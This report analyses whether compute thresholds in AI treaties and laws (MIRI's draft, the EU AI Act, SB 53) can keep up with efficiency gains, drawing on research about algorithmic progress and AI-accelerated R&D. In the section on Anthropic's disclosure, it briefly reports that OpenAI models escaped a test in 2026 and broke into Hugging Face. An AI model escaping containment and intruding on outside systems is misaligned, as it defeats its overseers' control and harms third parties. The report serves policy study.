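A capability that needs 10^25 FLOP of training today would exceed the limit in MIRI's draft agreement, which would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. The agreement would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. At 30% of their full speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP in a year.

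| Yearly fall in compute needed (g) | Time until 10^24 FLOP is enough | Time until a year on 16 H100s is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 3.8 years |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 2.3 years |
| 16-fold | 0.8 years | 1.5 years |
| 60-fold | 0.6 years | 1.0 year |

A developer can train the model legally once 10^24 FLOP is enough, and a developer who ignores the treaty can train it on an unmonitored cluster once a year on 16 H100s is enough. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes the same two problems and cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls 3-fold to 60-fold a year. Barnett thinks limits based on compute would probably stop working altogether if a single consumer graphics card were ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

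The higher rates almost certainly can't last for many years. If the compute needed fell 16-fold every year for five years, a single H100 could train a model that takes 10^25 FLOP today in about nine hours. At 60-fold a year, it would take 43 seconds. The catch-up studies cover less than three years, and much less for most capability levels, so their rates are best read as describing the first year or two after somebody reaches a new level.

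The relevant rate depends on the purpose of the compute limit. If governments want to keep small groups from reproducing an existing capability, the catch-up rates apply, because those groups can copy from stronger models. On the median estimate, a fixed limit at a tenth of the compute that capability needs today would keep it out of legal training runs for about ten months. If governments want to stop anyone from training a model more capable than today's best, the lower frontier rates apply, because there is no stronger model to learn from. If the compute needed falls sixfold a year, a limit at a tenth of the compute used in today's largest runs would last about 15 months.

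A treaty could instead lower the limit on a schedule. If the limit falls by a factor of s each year, the effective compute it allows grows by a factor of g/s. With s equal to 3, the allowed effective compute stays constant if g is also 3. If g is higher, the schedule is too slow to prevent growth, but it still delays developers. With g at 6, the allowed effective compute doubles each year, and developers need 3.3 years to gain a factor of ten, compared with 1.3 years under a fixed limit. With g at 16, they need 1.4 years instead of 0.8.

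Lowering the treaty's compute limit too fast would cause problems too. A limit that started at 10^24 FLOP and fell 16-fold a year would reach about 2.4 × 10^20 after three years. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, according to Pilz and colleagues. Within another year the limit would be well below that, and the treaty would ban useful scientific models unless it made exceptions for them. Inspectors would also have to find and monitor ever smaller clusters.

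Governments could avoid choosing a rate in advance by letting a technical body measure progress and adjust the limit every year. But the range around the sixfold estimate runs from 1 to 50, so the members could easily disagree about the right adjustment, and countries that wanted a looser limit could always cite a respectable low estimate. The body could do better if companies had to report the compute and test results of all their models, including unreleased ones. Barnett instead concludes that governments would probably also need to restrict some research to hold back AI progress for more than a few months.

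### Why large developers stay ahead

Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of rising efficiency. More developers can afford to train a model of a given ability (the access effect), and a developer with a fixed budget can train a more capable model than before (the performance effect). People who worry about hardware limits tend to stress the access effect, but the performance effect supports the view that AI progress can outrun those limits.

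Their model has three kinds of developer: a large company that spends heavily to advance the frontier, a smaller company, and an individual. Efficiency improves for all of them. The large company is the first to train an AI system with a new capability, the smaller one follows, and eventually the individual can do it too. By then the large company has a much more capable system.

Effective compute is E = C × A. If every developer has access to the same algorithms, A is the same for all of them, so the ratio between two developers' effective compute equals the ratio between their physical compute, and their order stays the same. Suppose one developer can use 10^26 FLOP and another 10^24. At g = 6, the smaller developer needs 2.6 years to match what the larger one can do today, but the larger one will still have a hundred times as much effective compute by then.

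The best argument for counting hardware, even as compute requirements fall, is that the developers with the most chips should still be the first to train models with new and possibly dangerous capabilities. Governments can find those developers by counting chips, without knowing their algorithms. Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing the largest users of compute can address the most severe risks, at least for a time. They propose using that time to test new models for dangerous capabilities and prepare defenses before smaller developers catch up.

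The gap may be even wider than the formula implies. The largest companies have increased their spending faster than everyone else. Their A is probably higher too, because they hire many of the best researchers and now publish little about their methods.

The gap between leading developers and others matters less for tasks with a ceiling on performance. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so the leaders have almost no room to improve and others can catch up. Some dangerous abilities may also have a ceiling. A model that can help someone make a pathogen remains dangerous even if a large company has a better one. The better model helps only if the company can use it for defense. Pilz and colleagues think this may work in cybersecurity, where a stronger model could find weaknesses before attackers do, but they warn that in biology the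 attacker may have the advantage.

A strict treaty would also weaken the performance effect. Large companies stay ahead because they can use more compute, but if every training run were limited to 10^24 FLOP, a company with a million chips could not legally train a larger model than one with a few thousand. Better algorithms would let all of them train more capable models within the limit, and the large companies would have no stronger models in reserve for defense. The argument for counting hardware would still apply to violators, since those with the most chips could train the most capable models and would also be the easiest to find.

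## Whether freezing hardware would also slow research on algorithms

How much a freeze on physical compute (C) would also slow gains in algorithmic efficiency (A) depends on how large the experiments behind useful discoveries need to be. If they need to be large, the freeze would constrain AI progress for longer than past rates of efficiency gain imply. If a handful of chips is enough, A would keep rising despite the freeze. AI models now do some of this research too, and a better model can do more of it on the same chips.

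### What past discoveries cost

The most direct evidence comes from *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025). Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, listed 36 pretraining improvements that Meta used in Llama 3 or the Chinese company DeepSeek used in DeepSeek-V3, including those inherited from three earlier models. Anyone can download both models, and their developers described the training in detail. The list covers only methods that developers used, so it leaves out ideas that were widely cited but not adopted.

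For each improvement, Barnett estimated the total compute used to train all the models in the original paper. The transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. Its inventors used one machine with eight chips, which together were less than a tenth as fast as one H100. Nine of the 36 improvements took almost no training. Most such methods do the same arithmetic more efficiently, so researchers need only brief tests, though sometimes on many chips. ZeRO, a technique for training across many chips, needed hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

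Barnett then checked how many of the 36 innovations would have been possible under a compute cap. About half needed no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. A cap of eight H100s would also have allowed about half. MIRI's draft treaty would leave clusters twice that size unmonitored.

Researchers who were short of compute would also run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones early, so a real cap might block even fewer discoveries. But discoveries take more compute than the published experiments used. Barnett could not count failed attempts that never reached a paper, and often missed later work showing that a method still helps in large models. The study also leaves out post-training methods and the companies' secret methods. It counts improvements without weighing them by how much they raised efficiency, so losing half of the list could mean losing a small part of the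 total gain or most of it.

The experiments are also getting bigger. The compute behind each improvement grew about 2.5-fold a year, leaving out the nine that took almost no training, and the speed of the hardware grew about 2.1-fold a year. If both trends continue to 2028, a typical improvement will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s, and Barnett thinks a cap at that level might slow research. A freeze on existing chips would be much looser. At the same rate of growth, a typical improvement would not need 100,000 H100s until about 2034. A company with that many chips would run short sooner because it runs many experiments at once, but probably not in the first year or two of a treaty.

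### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues at MIT reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They tried to explain the estimated 22,000-fold reduction in pretraining compute between 2012 and 2023. They started with a small modern transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to predict text equally well. Replacing most components made less than a twofold difference.

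The researchers also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the standard design before transformers. Together, all the changes reduced the compute needed 7.9-fold, less than the 21.7-fold expected from multiplying their separate gains. Adding published estimates for methods they had not tested brought the total to about 76-fold, which left a gap of nearly 300-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues closed most of the gap by changing the size of the models. They trained LSTMs and transformers with between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, the individual numbers in a model's weights. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of text prediction, and 29 times less to reach a more demanding level. When they extrapolated these results to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for compute budgets in 2023, even an early transformer came out 352 times more efficient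 than the LSTM.

| Source of the saving, at 2023 compute levels | Estimated saving |
|---|---|
| Replacing the LSTM with an early transformer | 352-fold |
| Better balance between model size and amount of training text | 3.7-fold |
| Everything else they included | 2.6-fold |
| Total | about 3,360-fold |

The first two savings grow with scale and make up 88% of the total, measured in logarithms because the gains multiply. So part of the seemingly steady progress in algorithms may come from growth in compute, because the same design saves more each year as developers use it in larger training runs. If C stopped growing, that part of the growth in A would stop too. Researchers might also overlook an advance as important as the transformer, since its advantage might not show up in small experiments. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including regulatory ones, may substantially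 slow progress in algorithms.

The MIT team reached the 352-fold figure by extending a curve far beyond the small models they trained, so a slight error in its slope would change the figure a lot. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, whose 22,000-fold estimate appeared in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), credited the transformer with only about 20% of the gains, compared with the MIT team's 72%. They acknowledged that their 20% might be too low if transformers make additional compute more productive.

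Data is another uncertainty, because the MIT team ran no experiments on it. If most of the gains come from better data, as Patel and Han found and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests, the effect of a freeze would depend on how much compute researchers need to find or produce that data, which neither Barnett nor the MIT team settles.

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Inventing the transformer took little compute, and most of its value came later, in large training runs. Under a freeze, companies would keep their large clusters, so they could still use a new design at today's scale and get its full benefit at that scale. They would lose only the extra benefit it would bring at larger scales.

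A lower cap on training runs would not take away the known gains either. The MIT team estimated a 3,360-fold saving at a training scale about 77 times smaller than the 10^24 FLOP that MIRI's draft allows. Even a violator with 16 H100s running at 30% of full speed could pass that smaller scale in about a month. If scale matters as much as the MIT team thinks, a treaty would mainly hold back methods that help only in runs larger than today's.

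### Whether more researchers can make up for fewer experiments

Economists treat compute and research labor as two inputs to research on algorithms. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. It is the percentage by which the ratio of the two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1%. If σ is above 1, enough extra labor can make up for missing compute, but if σ is below 1, the scarce input sets a ceiling on output.

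Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe the improvement of algorithms this way:

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

The left side is how fast A improves. K is the compute available for research, and L is research labor, human or AI. F combines them into research effort. The exponent φ reflects whether new ideas get easier or harder to find as algorithms improve, λ allows for waste when many researchers work in parallel, and θ is a constant. If compute and labor count equally, F takes this form:

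F = (½K^r + ½L^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

Suppose K and L both start at 1 and a treaty freezes K. The table gives the resulting research effort as labor grows.

| Research labor | Effort if σ = 0.5 | Effort if σ = 1 | Effort if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times as much | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| No limit | 2 | no limit | no limit |

If σ is 0.5, even an unlimited supply of brilliant researchers could at most roughly double research effort on frozen hardware. This compute bottleneck argument is the best reason to expect a hardware freeze to hold back AI research even after AI can do the researchers' work.

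Research labor would keep growing under a freeze, because better algorithms let the same chips run more copies of an AI researcher, or more capable ones. With σ above 1, progress could feed on itself without new chips, as long as ideas don't become harder to find too quickly. With σ below 1, Whitfill and Wu show that self-sustaining progress requires φ above 1, meaning that each advance makes the next proportional advance easier. They consider that implausible because it would imply that human researchers alone could set off explosive progress.

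Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and got two incompatible results. The first estimate uses raw compute as the input. Compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and companies responded by using much more of it per employee. This gives σ = 2.58, which means labor and compute substitute for each other easily.

In the second version, the input is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models grew so fast that each experiment became more expensive relative to researchers' pay, even as the price of a single operation fell. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests they could not do without the experiments. This version gives σ = −0.10. The model does not allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable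 from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

Neither number deserves much confidence. There are only 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, yet the second version is supposed to measure the effect of changes in that number. The first version has better data, but adding the size of training runs to the calculation changed its answer, which should not have happened if it were right.

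More recent work has not resolved the conflict. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI replacing human researchers on a fixed stock of chips. In the model, better technology lets each chip do more research and leaves fewer tasks that only humans can do. But the model leaves out the compute that experiments use, which the paper acknowledges could be the bottleneck. It is therefore relevant to how fast L could grow under a freeze, but provides little evidence about whether that growth would help.

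### Evidence from Anthropic and Google DeepMind

By 2026, AI was doing enough research for outsiders to look for its effect on the pace of progress. In September, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between mid-August and late October, interviewing about fifteen employees and reviewing internal data.

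METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). On Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. It also found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

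The public can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks among the missing items, and these would help most in predicting the effect of a freeze. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives the main figure some support, reporting that Anthropic's private estimate in August was also just below two.

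*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and that it saw no obvious bottleneck over the next year. This is only weak evidence that research can speed up without more hardware, because experiments use separate compute, which Anthropic may have increased.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic had good reason to buy more compute, because when AI helps researchers produce more ideas, a company gains from having more compute to test them. Tadepalli uses a model from Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, in which progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, so the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute (σ) equals 1. If labor and compute grew at the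 same rate, AI's help would account for 44% of the acceleration (55% of METR's 80%) and extra compute for another 36%.

The same model gives a rough estimate of a freeze's effect. If AI doubles the output of research labor, research goes twice as fast when the company also doubles its experimental compute and about 1.5 times as fast when compute stays fixed, so a freeze would cut the speedup by about half.

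Tadepalli infers the growth in experimental compute from Anthropic's incentives rather than measuring it. The calculation also assumes that extra compute stays equally cheap as a company uses more, which is probably false. The staff provide some support, though. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, quotes one researcher as "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute". Kwa (2026), a METR employee giving a personal view, reasoned similarly in July. Anthropic's staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and Kwa inferred from this that AI had more than doubled each researcher's output. Kwa expected a smaller effect on research as a whole, because research also needs compute.

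Google DeepMind's account differs from METR's findings at Anthropic. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), the company reported in October 2026 that its own progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code. Humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the company's usual trend, which DeepMind attributed to more compute and organizational investment. This modestly supports the bottleneck argument, because extra compute apparently sped up progress when a great deal of AI-written code had not done so significantly.

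Less than two months later, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements could be true if AI's help was keeping progress steady while new ideas became harder to find. Kavukcuoglu may also have been describing something newer than the October data, or speaking more loosely than the report.

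Neither company was working under a hardware freeze, so neither case shows how fast research goes when compute stops growing. The Anthropic evidence implies that A would probably keep rising, and the bottleneck argument implies that it would probably rise more slowly than before. Suppose a freeze halved the pace of algorithmic progress. The compute needed for a given capability would then fall about 2.4-fold a year, instead of the sixfold estimated for the most capable models. A limit at a tenth of the compute used in today's largest training runs would keep developers from matching those runs' capabilities for about two and a half years, compared with 15 months at the old pace. That delay would be worthwhile, but shorter than most Cold War arms negotiations.

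The delay also depends on what the treaty limits. Tadepalli thinks the argument favors restricting compute for research and development, but a limit on the size of training runs does not do that. At 30% utilization, a company with 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP every nine hours, or more than 900 a year. If 10^24 were the largest run anyone could legally make, each would be a full-scale experiment. Researchers who now have to guess from small tests how a method will work at full size could test it at that size. The limit could therefore remove the bottleneck that was supposed to slow them down, unless the treaty also limited total chips or required approval for such runs, as MIRI's draft does.

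## Legal thresholds at 10^25 and 10^26 operations

Several governments have already written compute thresholds into domestic rules, which provide limited evidence of how well a treaty's threshold might hold up over time. The rules require developers whose models exceed a threshold to report, test or publish more than other developers do, but none of them bans large training runs.

| Rule | Threshold | Main duties above it | Who can change the number |
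|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents | the Commission, unless the European Parliament or the member governments object |
| US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023 – January 2025) | 10^26 operations | tell the federal government about training plans, security and safety tests | the Secretary of Commerce |
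| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | publish safety information, report incidents | the state legislature |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | much the same as in California | the state legislature |

### How the rules work

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk" unless the developer can show otherwise. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission can also give a model below the threshold the same classification if it is equally capable.

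The Commission can change the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations by adopting a delegated act, a regulation that takes effect unless the Parliament or the member governments object in time. European lawmakers expected the threshold to go out of date, and Article 51 gives "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency" as reasons to change it.

President Biden's executive order set its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, with a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. It also required reports on any computing cluster that could perform 10^20 operations per second, equal to about 100,000 H100s. The Secretary of Commerce could update all these figures without asking Congress. A president can also revoke an executive order without Congress, and President Trump revoked this one on his first day in office, less than 15 months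 after Biden signed it. In September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, still complained of "inaction by Congress" in *Executive Order N-9-26*. In November, Representative Lori Trahan released an updated bill that would set a federal minimum standard, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

California kept the 10^26-operation threshold when Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Any developer above the threshold must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). Only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The committee had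 added a revenue test, initially set at $100 million, to avoid overburdening startups.

The California Legislature's earlier *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* would have let a state agency reset the threshold by regulation. Newsom vetoed it in 2024, partly because a law aimed at the largest models might give the public a false sense of security while smaller ones became just as dangerous. SB 53 shares that weakness and is harder to update, because the state department that must review its definitions every year, starting by January 2027, can only recommend changes. The Legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and require more legislation.

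Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and amendments in 2026 made it similar to California's SB 53. The original bill covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on training compute. The current version uses SB 53's revenue test, requires incident reports within 72 hours and takes effect in January 2027. Illinois has enacted a similar law, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

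### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

AI companies usually keep their training compute secret, but on December 4, 2026, Kaplan disclosed that most of that year's Claude models, including some of the most capable, were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP.

Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, wrote the same day that outsiders had generally overestimated Claude's training compute, and that a threshold of 10^26 alone could miss some highly capable models. He said rules should also consider what a model can do and how much AI is speeding up research. He acknowledged that publishing the information would help competitors but thought the issue had become too important for secrecy. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives the fullest account of his comments.

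The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that McCandlish also clarified that the figure includes post-training. SB 53 counts post-training too, so most of the 2026 Claude models apparently fell below its threshold of 10^26 operations. A company that has trained one model above the threshold is still subject to the law, but its duties apply only to models above it. Anthropic could therefore release one of the most capable models in the world without having to publish the safety report that SB 53 requires for models above the threshold.

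McCandlish's example of what the threshold had missed was a hack in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. SB 53 did not cover the hack, and Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both California bills, called that a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, then asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

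McCandlish blamed the gap on the reliance on 10^26, but a lower number might not have closed it, because SB 53 also defines a critical safety incident narrowly. A developer's loss of control of a model, for example, counts only if it kills or injures someone. A hack that hurt nobody could fall outside that part of the definition no matter how much compute went into the model.

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it listed the bill's threshold among the things to improve. Since June 2026 it has recommended a threshold of 10^25 operations for large developers, according to IT之家. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he thinks Anthropic trains its models more efficiently. A less efficient company would already exceed 10^26 with a similar model, so the change would affect it little. That makes the proposal look less self-serving,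 though nobody outside the companies can check how their efficiency compares.

At the sixfold yearly rate estimated for the most capable models, the compute needed for a given capability would have fallen about eightfold between the signing of SB 53 and Anthropic's disclosure. A model that needed 10^26 FLOP when Newsom signed the law would need about 1.2 × 10^25 by December 2026. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would therefore roughly restore the law's original coverage, but to maintain that coverage at the same rate of decline, the state would need to divide the threshold by ten again after another 15 months.

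### Most models, but perhaps not the largest

backslashN thought the disclosure was "really bad news" for international agreements that depend on verifying compute. Vladimir Nesov, another user of the forum, LessWrong, replied that Anthropic's claim covers most of its models, which leaves room for the largest to have used more. Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Ryan Greenblatt had earlier guessed about 10^27 for Mythos, another of Anthropic's largest models, according to *Over eight months of progress in two*.

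Nesov also guesses that methods introduced since Fable 5.0's pretraining make compute about three times as productive. If so, matching that model would still take 10^26 FLOP and matching its successor would take more, so a threshold of 10^26 would still cover the most capable models, at least when a developer first trains them. Nesov concludes that the damage to compute-based agreements depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need.

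These guesses may be too high, since Anthropic's disclosure showed that outsiders had overestimated its smaller models. Nesov had put the Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10^26 FLOP and now thinks several of them took less than 10^26. But the caution doesn't depend on the guesses, because Anthropic has not said that every Claude model was below 10^26 FLOP, and the exceptions are likely to be its largest models.

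Nesov's revision also exposes a problem with counting operations. Chips can calculate with 16-bit numbers or less precise 8-bit numbers. Nvidia's Rubin chips perform about 4.4 times as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, while older chips perform twice as many. The laws count both kinds of operation equally. An inspector who knew only how many Rubin chips a company had used, and for how long, could therefore misjudge its total by a factor of more than four.

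### The case for a rough filter

Compute thresholds are cheap to apply, since a developer can estimate the total in advance in two ways. One method starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × seconds × operations per second per chip × utilization

A company with 100,000 H100s at 30% utilization passes 10^25 FLOP in about four days and 10^26 in about 39. The other method starts from the model:

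training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words). That gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold of 10^25 but below the American threshold of 10^26. Checking a model against either threshold doesn't require running it or agreeing on which abilities are dangerous.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), recommend using the number of operations as an initial filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Regulators then use other evidence to decide what precautions each model needs. This spares most developers, including nearly all universities and startups, any extra work. According to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar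 point in response to critics who think AI companies want regulation to shut out competitors. He said that many of the rules Anthropic supported exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) gives another reason to accept a rough rule. Acting too early can lock in bad policies, while waiting can leave people unprotected. SB 53 deals with this by making the leading companies disclose evidence about risks, which lawmakers can use to write better rules later. On this view, the threshold only has to include enough of the important models to produce useful evidence. The December disclosure is a problem for 10^26 even by that standard, because the threshold missed some of the year's most capable models.

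A fixed number can also become too broad. When the EU adopted 10^25, very few models had used that much compute. Developers then spent more on training, and by mid-2025 Epoch AI had counted more than 30 such models, some of them no longer close to the frontier. A threshold meant to pick out the leading developers should rise as compute grows, but one meant to catch every model above a certain level of ability should fall as algorithms improve. A single number can't serve both purposes for long, which is a good reason to let regulators add or remove individual models, as the Commission can.

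### Why a ban between rivals has less room for error

When a domestic law's compute threshold covers a harmless model, the developer wastes some time on tests and paperwork, whereas a ban at the same threshold would prevent the model from being built. MIRI's draft agreement would set its ban at 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's reporting threshold, so it could mistakenly rule out many more useful models.

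Missing a dangerous model is worse in both cases, but a government has other ways to control companies on its own territory. In November 2026, California released recommendations for independent testing throughout development, emergency shutdown orders and baseline standards for all AI companies, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). If the legislature adopts them, a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations could still face oversight. A treaty partner has no such powers over a company in the other country. If a dangerous model falls below the treaty's limit, the other country can build it legally, and the only remedies may be to renegotiate the treaty or withdraw from it.

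A ban also gives developers a much stronger reason to stay just below the threshold. Staying below SB 53's threshold spares a company some reports, which is hardly a reason to weaken a flagship model. Under a ban, every company that wanted a better model would have to get more out of the permitted compute, so more talent and money would go into the efficiency gains that undermine the limit.

Compute figures are also harder to check between rivals. A domestic regulator can demand records, and SB 53 protects employees who report that a figure is false. Without such access, well-informed outsiders overestimated the compute behind widely used Claude models until Anthropic corrected them.

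### How long it takes to change the number

On July 9, 2025, Senator Scott Wiener expanded SB 53 into a transparency bill for the largest companies (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). Newsom signed it less than three months later, before New York finished its own law (Winshell, 2025, *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*), and it took effect in January 2026. It moved quickly partly because Wiener had already spent much of 2024 on SB 1047, and counting from that bill's introduction, California took almost two years.

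Changing the threshold could also take a while. Unless two-thirds of each house votes to make it urgent, a California bill passed in 2027 takes effect in January 2028, about a year and a half after Anthropic began recommending a threshold of 10^25 operations.

The EU procedure should be faster. After the Commission adopts a delegated act, the Parliament and the member governments have three months to object, and either can extend that period by three more. If drafting takes three months and neither extends the period, the process would take six months, though a disputed change could easily take a year.

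A treaty amendment normally needs every member's agreement and then ratification at home. New START, the fastest of the Cold War-style agreements, took 21 months from the opening of talks to entry into force. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), finds that even US states and friendly governments disagree about definitions and scope in AI law, and that such details have often delayed legislation.

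| Procedure | Time | Fall in compute needed at 3-fold a year | At 6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU delegated act, without delays | 6 months | 1.7-fold | 2.4-fold |
| California statute, June 2026 to January 2028 | 1½ years | 5-fold | 15-fold |
| Treaty at New START's pace | 1¾ years | 7-fold | 23-fold |
| Treaty at the pace of the SALT I talks | 2½ years | 16-fold | 88-fold |

At the sixfold rate, better algorithms would more than offset a tenfold cut in California's threshold before it took effect. At the threefold rate, the new threshold would still be about twice as strict as the old one was in June 2026.

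Treaties can have faster procedures if their members agree to them in advance. Under the Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, members can tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers. If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds vote can bind everyone, normally within six months of formal notice. An AI treaty with many members could adopt a similar rule. In a treaty between only the United States and China, a two-thirds vote would require both countries, so either could block a change unless the original treaty included a schedule of reductions or let an independent body set the threshold.

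## Reasoning models and computing power spent after training

The compute thresholds in European and American law apply only to training. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, found that none of the main thresholds imposes any duty on inference. This left little uncovered when models answered immediately, but since late 2024 developers have also improved results by letting trained models compute for longer before answering.

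### How longer thinking raises scores

OpenAI announced the first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. Before answering, o1 works through the problem in a long text called a chain of thought. OpenAI taught it to do this with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 learned to correct its mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones and drop an approach that wasn't working.

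The announcement included two graphs of o1's accuracy on the AIME, an exam for the best American high school mathematicians. Accuracy rose with the compute used for reinforcement learning and with the compute used for each answer. Both graphs showed compute on a logarithmic scale, so each further gain in accuracy required multiplying the compute.

GPT-4o, an earlier model without this training, solved 12% of the 2024 problems, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each. Allowing more attempts raised o1's scores further without any retraining. It scored 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts, and 93% when a scoring program ranked 1,000 attempts. In a programming olympiad, a version of o1 earned 213 points with 50 submissions per problem and 362 points, enough for a gold medal, with 10,000.

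Reinforcement learning uses a lot of inference because the model has to generate the attempts it learns from. For Grok 4, xAI reportedly spent about as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pretraining. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

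In September 2026, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds even when the outside force on the fluid is smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) credits about 10,000 AI agents, copies of a model that could run code, look things up and message one another. They found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. By then they had sent 2.7 million messages and written about 130 billion tokens. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

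A model performs roughly 2 FLOP per parameter for every token it writes. OpenAI's account doesn't give the model's size. If the model uses a trillion parameters, writing 130 billion tokens took about 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP, a quarter of the largest training run that MIRI's draft treaty would allow. The real total was higher, because the agents also had to read. Scher and Thiergart use 20% as an example of chip utilization during inference, and at that rate the writing alone would have occupied about 4,000 H100s for the 88 hours.

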